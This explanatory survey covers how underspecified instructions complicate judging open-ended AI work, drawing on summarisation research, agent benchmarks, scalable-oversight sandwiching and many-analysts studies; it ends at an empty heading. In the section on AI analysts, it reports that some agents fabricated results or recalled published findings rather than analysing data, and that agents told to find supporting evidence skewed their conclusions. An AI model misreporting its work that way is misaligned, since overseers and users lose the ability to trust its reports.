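# Underspecified instructions and unclear intent in judging open-ended AI work

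## What it means for a task to be underspecified

People increasingly give AI systems work that has no answer key, such as writing a report or surveying a body of research. The instruction is usually short, and its writer leaves unstated much of what would make the result good. A task is underspecified when its instruction does not settle which results would count as correct. The evaluator, whether a person or another model, then has to decide what the writer meant as well as how good the work is.

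Suppose a manager types "Summarise last quarter's customer complaints for the leadership meeting" into an AI system that can open the company's complaint records. The manager might want to know how many complaints came in, what they were about, and which kinds are growing. Or the manager might want a few telling cases, with enough detail for the leaders to understand what happened to those customers. If the meeting has to produce decisions, the manager might want recommended actions, with the complaints as supporting evidence.

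Suppose the system returns a page of accurate figures: 1,240 complaints, up 8% on the previous quarter, with late deliveries the largest group and refund errors the fastest growing. This is good work if the manager wanted counts and trends. It is close to useless if the manager wanted cases that the leaders would remember, and checking the numbers again won't reveal the problem.

This difficulty long predates today's language models. In *Automatic summarising*, Karen Sparck Jones (1998) argued that nobody can evaluate a summary properly without knowing what it is for, and that a general-purpose summary is an illusion. She broke purpose down into the situation in which people will use the summary, who they are, and what they will use it for. For a service that summarises book reviews for public librarians, she suggested that the right test is whether librarians make the same purchases from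 the summaries as they would from the full reviews.

*Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) later measured this effect. Annotators summarised 100 news articles, about 17 sentences long on average, and highlighted the sentences they had relied on. In one condition they covered whatever they thought most important, and in the other their summary had to answer three given questions. At least three of the five annotators agreed on 0.627 important sentences per article without the questions and 1.392 with them. Stating a purpose more than doubled agreement, but all five annotators still agreed on a sentence only about once in every four articles. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the measure itself, because two sentences in a news story often carry the same fact.

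### Instruction, intent and reading

The instruction is what the person tells the system. Intent is what the person wants from the task, stated or not. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes an agent that does what its user instructs from one that does what its user intends. Gabriel gives the example of an AI system trained to maximise its score in a racing game, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Gabriel also distinguishes intent from what would be good for the person. A manager may be unwise to want a reassuring summary, but that is still the manager's intent.

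People don't think to write down much of what they want from a task. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, distinguishes a user's immediate desires from the goals behind them and from implicit standards that a reply should meet. In one of its examples, someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want the content changed. A heavy rewrite could therefore be the wrong result even if it improved the essay.

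A reading is one complete way of filling an instruction's gaps, which lets a judge call work right or wrong. "Counts and trends" stands for many readings, because a complete one would also specify the length, the dates that "last quarter" covers, and whether angry social media posts count as complaints.

An evaluation also needs a reference intent, the reading of the task it treats as correct when scoring the work. Ideally this matches what the person wanted, but it may not. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) takes its title from a question in a widely used test set. The answer on file is Manchester City. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered Leicester City, which was scored as a mistake. But England's second division is called the Championship, and Leicester City has played in it. When the researchers had models rewrite unclear questions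 to be fully specified, scores mostly went up. On one test set, GPT-4o's score rose from 34.6% to 51.8%. The rewriting models could see the expected answers, so this gain is an upper limit on how much of the failure was due to unclear questions.

### Two ways a verdict can go wrong

Write q(work, reading) for the quality of a piece of work under a given reading. The score that a judge ought to give is q(work, meant), where "meant" is the reading the person had in mind. The judge applies some reading too, perhaps a different one, and the gap between the judge's score and the right score then splits into two parts:

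score − q(work, meant) = [score − q(work, applied)] + [q(work, applied) − q(work, meant)]

The first bracket is judging error, where the verdict is wrong even under the reading the judge applied. The second is the damage from applying a reading the person did not mean.

In the constructed example, suppose the manager wanted counts and trends, and the page of figures deserves 8 out of 10 on that reading but only 3 as a set of telling cases. A judge who assumes the manager wanted cases gives it 3. That score is five points too low without any judging error, and more time or expertise would not have helped. Another judge reads the request correctly but wrongly believes the 8% rise is a miscalculation, and gives the page 5. The three-point shortfall is all judging error, and better checking would fix it.

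The two errors can also cancel. A careless judge might assume that the manager wanted cases, but like the tidy charts and give the page an 8. That score is exactly right, but only because the judge made two five-point mistakes in opposite directions. Someone who only compared each judge's score with the correct score would conclude that this judge was the best.

The judge often cannot know which reading of a request the person meant. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) call evaluating replies to such requests an ill-posed task. One of their examples is "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and mental alertness may suit many people but be unacceptable for someone with certain health conditions. A judge who sees only the question and the answer has to make assumptions about who asked.

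### Ambiguity, missing information and taste

An instruction is ambiguous when its wording or other cues support more than one reasonable reading. "The last quarter of the year" is ambiguous in a company whose financial year starts in April and whose staff also talk in calendar quarters. An instruction has missing information when it omits a requirement that the judge will still hold the work to. If the leadership team never allows customers' names in its papers and the manager forgets to mention it, nobody can work out the rule from the request alone.

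Both kinds of gap appear in tests of agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task in many steps. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes full, ambiguous and incomplete versions of 48 agent tasks. In one task, which is to produce a sales report, the full version names the authoritative source of the data, the ambiguous version mentions only the available sources, and the incomplete version leaves out the guidance on sources and the details of how to submit the report. The benchmark scores every version against the same intended task, including restrictions that the agent never saw. This strict scoring is defensible because a file that is off limits remains so even if the user forgot to mention it.

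It is not clear whether missing or ambiguous information does more harm. In *AM-Bench*, agents succeeded less often when information was missing than when it was ambiguous, whether it concerned the goal, the context or the constraints. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made underspecified tasks by deleting or blurring parts of clear ones, and found that a vague phrase such as "the file" could be especially troublesome. Agents guessed confidently and wrongly, when they might have noticed the gap if the information had been missing altogether. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because agents in *AM-Bench* got no reply when they asked a question. *AM-Bench* estimates that if every agent that asked had received the full information, missing goals would have done less harm than ambiguous ones.

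Terminology in this literature is somewhat inconsistent. Pu and colleagues use "underspecification" only for missing information and treat ambiguity separately, while *AM-Bench* uses one term for both. The broader usage is more convenient for a judge, since missing information and ambiguity both leave open which reading of the task to apply.

The narrower usage can be defined exactly. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a problem underspecified if the known facts leave more than one answer possible. They measure how underspecified it is by k, the smallest number of further facts that is sure to settle the answer. Suppose a hidden animal can swim, and the candidates are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers will always identify it, but no two facts are sure to, so k is 3. One fact is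 enough if the animal turns out to have gills, since only the shark does. This measure works because the puzzle comes with a finite list of facts and strict rules connecting them, which nobody can write out for the complaints summary.

Research requests tend to be open in this looser way. Malaviya and colleagues give the example "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" and class it as open-ended, by far the most common type among the benchmark queries they sorted. The request doesn't specify who will read the summary, and a virologist and an investor need different surveys. They may not even agree on how far back "recent" goes, although no word in the request has two competing senses.

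Matters of taste are a separate case. Suppose the manager confirms that the summary should cover three cases on one page, with no names. Two summaries meet the request equally well, one dry and one vivid, and colleagues disagree about which is better. If the manager would accept either, there is no unstated requirement to discover. A rough test for missing information is whether the requester's answer to a question could change which work counts as right. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle list "Recommend the best smartwatches available in 2023" as a request with an undetermined standard or preference. If the user replies that battery life is what matters, then a good part of what looked like pure taste was missing information.

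If a person's instructions don't mention something, that is poor evidence that they don't care about it. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, describe a developer who writes detailed instructions for an AI trip adviser but doesn't say whether it should remind travellers about visas. The developer may be indifferent, but the researchers think it at least as likely that the developer never noticed the gap and will discover it when a customer is turned away at a border. Other people couldn't say what they want even if asked, because they haven't formed an intent yet. *Specifications* (2024) gives the example of a user who may not know what a good poem looks like before seeing one.

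### Scalable oversight and the sandwiching experiment

The distinction between the two errors also matters for research on scalable oversight, which develops methods to help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably check unaided. These methods are hard to test because telling whether the supervision succeeded requires someone who can check the work.

Cotra proposed a way around this, called sandwiching, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people (the non-experts) and less capable than another (the experts). The non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model. Under the rules in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), the non-experts may use the model however they like but may take no help from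 the experts, including from their existing written materials. The experts take part only at the end of each round, when they judge how well the non-experts did. For example, people with no medical training might try, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature, to make a model give only appropriate medical advice.

Bowman and colleagues describe the non-experts as people who understand the task but lack some of the skill or knowledge it needs. This assumes that everyone interprets the task the same way, so any shortfall reflects the difficulty of checking. That assumption is reasonable for a question about drug doses, but much less so for the "fuzzy" tasks Cotra most wanted to study, such as summarising and giving advice, where no simple formula can determine whether the model did well.

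The complaints summary could be the task in a sandwiching experiment (again a constructed case), with new employees supervising the model and the head of customer service acting as the expert. The employees check every figure correctly and approve the page of counts, but the expert marks it down because it contains no recommendations. The result is recorded as a failure of oversight, even though the employees made no errors in checking. If the employees and the expert both take the request to be about counts, the result is instead recorded as a success, but the manager, who wanted recommendations, has none to bring to the meeting.

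### Why fixed answer options hide the problem

Bowman and colleagues avoided this trouble in their first experiment by using multiple-choice questions, with an answer key in place of the experts. People working with a chat model did better than either the people or the model alone. The researchers list their reliance on unambiguous multiple-choice questions as one limitation of that result.

Answer options make marking easier, and they can also settle which meaning of an ambiguous question applies. Suppose someone asks, "What was the main problem in last quarter's complaints?" Late deliveries caused the most complaints, but refund errors lost the most money. If the options are late deliveries, rude staff, broken packaging and a confusing website, a person who was thinking about money won't find refund errors on the list and will choose late deliveries like everybody else. Without the options,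 two well-informed people could give different answers because one is thinking about the number of complaints and the other about the money lost.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, examined how much benchmark questions depend on their answer options. They removed the options from two well-known benchmarks and had two annotators rate whether each question was still specific enough to answer and had a single correct answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions chosen for their quality, 126 of 198 passed. On a sample of 800 questions from the broader MMLU-Pro, 493 passed, even though a model had already screened out many that made no sense without their options. Questions in law, psychology and history were eliminated most often. Some of the rejected questions were clear but had several right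 answers.

For the questions that survived, a language model could mark free-form answers about as reliably as a person by comparing each one with the answer on file. Chandak and colleagues say this method does not carry over to tasks such as summarising. To mark the complaints summary this way, someone would first have to decide whether the manager wanted figures, cases or recommendations, and then write a reference summary to compare it with.

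## Finding the gaps in an instruction and counting its plausible readings

The first step in deciding what the manager wanted from the complaints summary is to list everything the request leaves open. Pu and colleagues offer a useful checklist in LHAW (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows), their method for turning clear agent tasks into underspecified ones. After studying how agents failed on 33 office tasks, they settled on four kinds of information that an instruction can lack: the goal (what to produce and what counts as finished), inputs (the files, data or tools to use), context (background knowledge such as jargon and house rules) and constraints (limits, thresholds and methods). AM-Bench has six kinds of gap, but four are enough here.

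In the complaints request, the goal could be figures, cases or recommendations. Social media posts might or might not count, and "last quarter" could follow the calendar or financial year. These three gaps alone allow twelve possible readings.

The evaluator next merges readings that would accept the same work. If the financial year starts in April, the most recent quarter covers the same three months on either calendar, so the twelve readings become six. The evaluator then weights the six readings by plausibility and checks which of the remaining gaps change the outcome.

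Researchers disagree about when two readings are the same. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) treats them as one if they lead to the same answer. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) merges readings by meaning instead. One of its examples is "What is the tallest building in the world?", which could be about the highest occupied floor or the tip of the spire. Both readings may give the same building today, but their answers to a follow-up question could differ. The same-answer rule is better suited to scoring finished work, because readings that accept the same work give the same verdict. Merging by meaning is safer if the work will continue.

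Judging how plausible each reading is is harder than listing the readings. Nahum and colleagues have a model estimate the plausibility of all the listed readings together. For example, someone who asks whose face is on the ten-dollar bill probably means the American one, although Canada and Australia have ten-dollar bills too. But a model's own probabilities can be a poor guide. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) had older OpenAI models guess an animal by asking yes-or-no questions, and chose each question by how evenly it split a sample of candidate animals. The questions worked better when the candidates were weighted equally than when they were weighted by the model's probabilities. The researchers had picked the 15 target animals arbitrarily, though, which favours equal weights, so the result may not carry over to managers, who don't pick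 what they want arbitrarily.

### The effective number of readings

Suppose (a constructed case) that four readings of the complaints request are left. Counts and trends has a weight of 50%, telling cases 30%, counts broken down by region 10%, and recommended actions 10%. The usual measure of how open this leaves the request is entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.230 + 0.230 ≈ 1.17 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Most people find nats unintuitive, so it helps to convert the entropy into an effective number of readings, exp(H), which here is about 3.2. The request is about as open as one with 3.2 equally likely readings. Four equally likely readings would give 4, and a single certain reading would give 1.

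If two judges each picked a reading at random using these weights, they would pick different readings 64% of the time.

The effective number depends on how finely the evaluator divides the readings. If the evaluator splits "counts and trends" into a version with charts and a version with tables, at 25% each, the effective number rises from 3.2 to 4.5. If the manager would happily take either version, the request itself hasn't changed, so the evaluator has to merge such readings before weighting them.

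Even a careful count can mislead, because one piece of work may satisfy several readings. A page with regional counts, overall trends and three short cases could satisfy every reading except recommended actions, and those readings make up 90% of the weight. A request whose only gap is whether to name the customers, with both options equally likely, has fewer effective readings (2) but is riskier. No page can both name the customers and leave them out, so the best possible page has a 50% chance of being right. An evaluator should therefore report, next to the effective number, the largest share of the weight that any single piece of work could cover.

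### Asking for a list

The most direct way to find the readings is to ask people or a model to write them out, but people are slow at this. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Orchid, a benchmark of programming tasks with deliberately ambiguous requirements. Experts confirmed that each of 1,312 requirements had at least two plausible readings that would produce programs that behave differently. Checking and revising the requirements took more than 246 hours, or over 11 minutes for each short function.

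Models are much faster. Nahum and colleagues prompted one to write clarified versions of an input, grouped the versions that meant the same thing, and computed the entropy of the groups. Across three benchmarks, the method scored a random ambiguous input above a random clear one about 63% of the time, compared with 61% for the best method that also generated answers and 50% for guessing. It needed between 4 and 26 times fewer output tokens, but it is still a weak detector of ambiguity.

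Asking a model whether an instruction is ambiguous works worse. On Orchid, the models (all from 2025 or earlier) often recognised ambiguous requirements, but only about half of those they flagged were ambiguous. Since the benchmark pairs each ambiguous version with a clear original, a model that flagged everything would also have been right about half the time.

A model also lists only the readings it can come up with. Tang and colleagues give the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but a model that has information about only one of the films will list only one reading. On AmbigQA, a set of questions with human-annotated readings, larger models could give answers for more of the readings, but even the strongest fell well short of covering them all. In the complaints case, the missing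 reading might be that the finance director insists on a particular template, which no outsider could guess.

The opposite error is to invent readings. Tang and colleagues check for this by having the model propose an answer, rewrite the question so that only that answer should be correct, and then answer the rewritten question several times from scratch. They keep the reading only if the model consistently gives the original answer.

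The wording of the prompt also affects how diverse the answers are. When Kobalczyk and colleagues asked for a diverse and representative set of ten animals instead of ten animals, the list's diversity score rose from 0.46 to 0.57. With thirty animals, it rose only from 0.58 to 0.60, so the added wording helps most when the list is short.

### Sampling many answers

Another approach is to have a model do the task many times and see how much the results differ. In *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023), a model writes several programs for the same request, and the system runs them on the same test inputs. If the outputs are identical, the system treats the request as clear. Otherwise it groups the programs by behaviour, and the model compares the groups to work out what to ask the user.

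This procedure flagged 140 of 427 short programming problems. After people answered the questions, GPT-4's success rate across the whole benchmark rose from 71% to 81%. But these people could see test cases with the expected outputs, so their answers may have given the model hints as well as clarifying the request. Kobalczyk and colleagues point out that examples of correct output can improve a model's code even when the task is already clear.

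Grouping programs by behaviour works only if the test inputs reveal their differences. One Orchid requirement is to remove duplicate occurrences from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, one reasonable program drops every number that repeats and returns 1, 3, 5. Another keeps the first copy of each and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Both programs return the same list when given 1, 2, 3, so an evaluator who tried only lists without repeats would count one reading instead of two. Written work has no test inputs, so the evaluator has to choose how similar two summaries must be to belong to the same group. A looser threshold gives fewer readings.

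A more serious problem is that varied answers may come from a weak model rather than an open task. Yang and colleagues measured how often two programs by the same model gave different test results. On Orchid's easier problems, GPT-4's programs conflicted 14% of the time when the requirement was clear and 28% when it was ambiguous, as one would hope. On the harder problems, programs by CodeLlama, a much weaker model from 2023, conflicted 50% of the time on clear requirements and 48% on ambiguous ones, so anyone relying on CodeLlama would conclude that the clear requirements were slightly more ambiguous.

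Kobalczyk and colleagues avoid this confusion by defining ambiguity without reference to any model. They call a task ambiguous if some solutions meet all its stated requirements but are unacceptable to the person who set it. This is the right definition for an evaluator, but applying it requires knowing what that person would accept.

Samples can also agree when the instruction is unclear. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, one accepted any of several, and one lacked a detail it needed. They tried 16 measures of uncertainty on five models. When a detail was missing, the models mostly picked one reading and stuck to it, so their answers looked confident. When several answers were right, as in "Give me an example of an animal that lives in the desert", good answers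 looked uncertain because they differed. Ten runs of the complaints task might all produce a page of figures just because the model defaults to that.

The pattern of answers alone may be enough to tell these cases apart, and *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) takes this approach. However, *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that even a combination of many uncertainty measures did not separate ambiguity from model error. Adding a separate ambiguity classifier improved error prediction across models and datasets.

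### Rewriting the instruction

Input clarification ensembling, which Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, combines listing with sampling. A model writes several clarifications of the input, such as "This country refers to the US" for the question "Who is the president of this country?" It then answers the question under each clarification. The entropy of all the answers pooled together splits exactly into two parts:

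entropy of pooled answers = disagreement between clarified versions + average entropy within each version

Suppose a question has two equally likely clarifications, and the model's pooled answers to them are half A and half B, which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats. If the model always answers A to one version and B to the other, all of that entropy comes from disagreement between versions, and asking the user which one they meant would remove it. If the model answers A and B equally often on each version, all of the entropy is within versions, and asking would not reduce it. Sampling answers to the original question could show the same even split in both cases.

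Hou and colleagues treat the within-version part as an estimate of what the model doesn't know, because they assume ambiguity is the only other source of uncertainty. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that this assumption matters, because even a perfect model that knows exactly what the user meant will be uncertain if the outcome itself can vary. They use several models as well as several clarifications, and split the uncertainty into three parts. Specification uncertainty is how much better the prediction should get once the intent is known, and can be reduced by asking the user a question. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's shortcomings, and can be reduced by using a better model. Neither remedy reduces the residual uncertainty, which in the complaints case might include pure matters of taste.

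Measuring specification uncertainty separately helps. When Vashurin and colleagues deleted key information from text passages, specification uncertainty was higher for a damaged passage than for an intact one about 78% of the time. On naturally ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, the figure was 60–67%, compared with about 52% for total uncertainty, which is barely better than guessing.

Nahum and colleagues object to using answers to measure ambiguity at all. A model that knows only one *Jungle Book* film may give the same name for two different clarifications of a question, so the ambiguity is missed. Or two clarifications may mean the same thing, but a small difference in wording leads the model to a different answer, which is then wrongly counted as ambiguity. Long pieces of work also raise a practical problem, since every extra sample is another complete report. It is usually sensible to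 start by listing the possible readings and to save full runs for the gaps that look important.

### Testing whether a gap changes the outcome

LHAW tests how much a gap matters by removing information from a clear instruction and observing what agents do. A language model first breaks the instruction into small pieces of information. It scores each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for how critical it is, and again for how easily an agent could guess it. Priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability), so a file name that is essential and impossible to guess gets the highest priority.

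The model then deletes the piece or replaces it with something vague or generic. For example, one task specifies sky-blue header cells in a spreadsheet, with the exact colour code. The vague replacement is "a specific shade of blue", and the generic one is "an appropriate color". Agents completed 30% of the office tasks after deletion and 19% after the vague replacement. For the published benchmark, Pu and colleagues used only deletion, removing one or two pieces at a time.

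Next, agents attempt each altered task several times, and the researchers compare which checkpoints each run passed. A gap is outcome-critical if every run fails, divergent if at least one run succeeds but the runs end differently, and benign if they all succeed in the same way. Sometimes the deletion creates a different but complete task. For example, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" might become "Find me all users", and every agent would complete the new task correctly but fail every checkpoint. The researchers use a model as a judge to identify such cases, then discard them. Of 233 altered office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign, and 18 were new tasks.

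The final benchmark has 285 altered tasks from three existing benchmarks. Pu and colleagues tested agents on them with and without a simulated user, a language model that had the original instruction and answered only questions about the deleted pieces. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed at least once in three runs, averaged over four or five models that were current in early 2026.

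| Benchmark | Full instruction | With gaps | With gaps and a simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using many tools) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

The size of these drops partly reflects the researchers' choice to make half of the altered MCP-Atlas tasks outcome-critical, so the breakdown by type of gap is more informative. On the outcome-critical MCP-Atlas tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 100% to 14%, and recovered to 70% when it could ask questions. On the benign ones, it still scored 90% without asking.

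Agents that asked more questions did not reliably succeed more often. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points on MCP-Atlas when they could question the simulated user, but Sonnet asked fewer than half as many questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its runs and gained 22 points, while Sonnet asked in 11% and gained nothing. Agents also responded to what they knew about the user. Sonnet asked 266 questions across 300 MCP-Atlas runs when the instructions described the user as a supervisor waiting to help. When they described a busy executive, it asked 124 and made less progress.

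LHAW's labels depend on the agents that produced them. Without the simulated user, GPT-5.2 completed none of the outcome-critical SWE-Bench Pro tasks, but the other three models completed 26% to 45%. The labels also depend on the number of runs. If an agent would guess the missing detail correctly one time in five, three runs will all fail about half the time, making a divergent gap look outcome-critical.

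An agent's ability also affects the results, especially in the office tasks. Pu and colleagues wanted tasks that agents could complete with the full instruction, but so few office tasks met that standard that they accepted partial success. Even with the full instruction, agents completed only 45–63% of the office tasks labelled outcome-critical. Some of the failures after deletion would have happened anyway, so a fair test has to compare the same agent on the same task with and without the gap.

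Written work has no checkpoints, but an evaluator can run a similar test on it by preparing one version for each way of filling a gap and keeping everything else the same. Suppose 6 of the 1,240 complaints came from social media. The page of figures would look almost identical without them, and a sensible judge would give the same verdict. If 400 came from social media, leaving them out could change which problem tops the list, and the evaluator would need to find out what the manager meant.

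## How one research question yields many defensible analyses

The difference between two summaries of the same complaints is hard to measure, but two statistical analyses of the same data produce numbers that anyone can compare. Data analysis is therefore a good field for studying what happens when competent people all work from one short instruction.

In the best-known experiment, *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. All the teams had the same records, covering 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of four European countries and every referee those players had encountered in their careers.

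The estimates, expressed as odds ratios, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means skin tone makes no difference. The median was 1.31, meaning the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction, and nine found no significant effect.

The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Twenty teams adjusted for a player's position, eleven for height, and three for nothing except the number of games. Incompetence doesn't seem to explain the spread. The nine teams with the most statistical experience disagreed with one another about as much as the rest did, and the analyses that other teams trusted most had almost the same median as the others (1.31 and 1.28).

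### Did the teams answer the same question?

The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reanalysed the data and concluded that the teams' results differed mostly because the question was unclear. From the teams' reports, they identified at least four readings of it. The literal reading calls for a simple comparison of dark-skinned and light-skinned players, with no adjustments. Most teams took the question to be about racial bias, which means comparing players who are alike in everything else that might earn them a red card. Other teams looked for whatever best predicted red cards and checked whether skin tone was among the predictors. A few knew that many others were doing the standard analyses, so they tried something unusual.

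An analysis of racial bias should adjust for a player's position, because defenders get more red cards, but a literal comparison of red-card rates should not. Two teams of analysts can therefore disagree about whether to adjust for position without either having made a mistake.

Auspurg and Brüderl then settled on racial bias as the question and ran 486 regression models, one for every combination of the adjustments and codings they considered reasonable. The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the original, but the standard deviation was 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the teams.

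This comparison exaggerates how much a clear question helps. Two teams with estimates near 2.9 account for much of the original spread, and without them the standard deviation is about 0.18. The 486 models also share one basic method and one way of preparing the data, while real teams differ in both. The ten teams that were clearly studying racial bias are a better guide, and their estimates had a standard deviation of 0.10. The sample is small, but it suggests that a clear question removes a good part of the ordinary spread, though not all of it.

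Breznau and Rinke faced a similar objection to their study, in which 73 teams tested one hypothesis about immigration and social policy. The teams drew 89 conclusions. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23, and judged that the data could not test it in 12. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) agree that researchers should specify hypotheses more carefully, but they think evidence is still lacking on how much variation this would remove.

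Some later evidence suggests that a shared research design may not bring results closer together. In one study, 146 research teams estimated the effect of the same policy, first with few constraints and then with a shared design. The range covered by the middle half of their estimates grew from 3.1 percentage points to 4.0.

### AI analysts with an AI auditor

Studies with human teams can take years to organise. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, used AI agents instead, and ran almost 5,000 analyses with four models from 2025. They used three datasets:

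- the football records, with the original question about red cards
- a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which the agents used to test whether AI assistance makes programmers slower
- a long-running survey of American voters, which the agents used to test whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely.

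Each agent received the data, the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, such as the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card. It made every other choice itself, wrote and ran the code, and declared the hypothesis supported or not. Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity so that agents would not disagree just because they were estimating different things. This worked only partly for the football data, because "adjusted" doesn't specify which variables to adjust for, and the choice of variables was one of the main differences between the human teams.

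In pilot runs, some agents made up their results, and others recalled the published football findings instead of analysing the data. The researchers therefore had another model audit the full transcript of every run. It checked, among other things, whether the agent had estimated the right quantity, whether the method suited the data, and whether the reported numbers matched what the code produced. The auditor passed 3,303 of 4,946 runs, or 67%.

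Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four analysts. Its own runs had the lowest rejection rate, at 18%. It may just have been the best analyst, but a model is also likely to miss mistakes that it would make itself.

The results still differed after the rejected runs were removed. On the voter survey, the approved analyses differed even on whether the effect was positive or negative.

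Bertran and colleagues also varied the persona in the prompt. Some agents got neutral instructions, and others were told that the hypothesis was probably false or probably true. The rest were told to search for the analysis that best supported the hypothesis, and the most extreme prompt added "I DONT CARE HOW". The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most extreme prompt than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the voter survey and 66 on the programming trial.

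Telling an agent what to expect made little difference, but telling it to search caused large shifts. The auditor rejected 57% of runs with the most extreme prompt and 23% of neutral runs, but the approved runs were still skewed towards the hypothesis. The choice of model mattered too, especially on the football and programming data.

Few users would write such an extreme prompt, but Bertran and colleagues point out that asking an AI assistant to find supporting evidence is a milder version of it. A manager who types "Find evidence that the new courier is causing complaints" may get a sound analysis that a neutral request would not have produced.

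### The same prompt, run again

Results vary even if nobody changes the prompt or the model. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six models how often government departments in New Brunswick reappoint people to public posts. The models had to combine 12 annual files, identify the reappointments, calculate each department's rate, and fit a regression of that rate on the number of appointments. The researchers wrote the instructions roughly as a manager might brief a junior analyst. They ran 48 combinations of model, prompt format and temperature (which controls how random the output is) ten times each.

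Runs with identical settings gave regression slopes of different sizes, and sometimes of opposite sign, even at a temperature of zero. The slopes fell into clusters, which Cui and Alexander traced mostly to data preparation. For example, to identify a reappointment, the code has to determine which of a person's records came first. When two records tie, their order depends on the sorting method, which the instructions didn't specify. Runs also differed in whether they kept records with no department name.

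The opposite signs had little practical effect here. Most runs found no significant relationship, as the human analyst had, so many of the opposite signs came from small estimates on either side of zero. A few runs, though, would have led to a different conclusion. The models had to write their code without seeing any results, so an agent that can inspect its output and correct itself might behave differently.

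### Testing a published specification

Inexpensive AI analyses can also show how much a written method leaves open. Bertran and colleagues propose giving AI analysts a published study's documented specification, including the quantity it estimated, the type of model and the main control variables, and letting them make all the other choices. The documented choices are then the same in every run, so any spread in the results comes mainly from choices the publication did not mention. If the spread is wide, researchers can look for the choices behind it and specify them next time.

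Agents followed the method of one human team from the football study but could depart from it where they thought that was justified. Their estimates clustered around the team's original estimate, and the undocumented choices did not change the conclusion.

This is good evidence that the team described its method well enough for others to repeat it, but not that the method was the right one. The team's odds ratio was 1.18, and it was one of the nine teams that found no significant effect, so results that closely match its own conflict with the conclusion of the other twenty. A tight cluster could also just reflect a shared default, such as a common way of handling missing data that the specification didn't cover.

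### Choices that no list anticipated

To find out which choices matter, researchers usually start with a list of possible choices, which may be incomplete. Bertran and colleagues sorted the agents' decisions into fixed categories, but in one set of 207 football analyses, about a third of the 1,120 decisions didn't fit any category.

*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) starts from the analysts' code instead. A language model picks out each decision in each script, together with any explanation in the written report. It then groups decisions that do the same thing into options, and rival options into forks. Options are rivals if one competent analyst couldn't use both in the same script. For example, leaving out players with no skin-tone rating and estimating their ratings are two options at one fork, because the main analysis can't do both. Adjusting for height and adjusting for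 age are separate decisions, because an analyst can do both.

Balaji and colleagues applied this to 204 of the AI football analyses and 19 of the human ones, and found 317 forks. The exact number means little, because repeating the last grouping step on identical input gave between about 281 and 317 forks. The common forks were much more stable, and all 40 that more than ten analyses had reached appeared again when the researchers rebuilt the whole map. Only 17 forks were both common (reached by at least a quarter of the analyses) and seriously contested.

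The fixed list omitted 60% of the decision points that analyses reached most often. Reading the reports would not have identified all the missing ones, because the reports described only about 64% of the decisions in the AI analysts' code and about 53% of those in the human teams' code.

The method for calculating standard errors was the best predictor of whether an AI analysis supported the hypothesis, and was almost three times as important as the next most important choice. Together, the choices predicted this verdict much better than they predicted the size of the effect. This makes sense because standard errors help determine whether an effect is significant but usually give little information about its size.

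These are only correlations, because the agents picked their own combinations of choices. A prompt that pushed an agent towards one favourable choice probably pushed it towards others. The results also come from one model on one dataset.

### Judging a set of analyses

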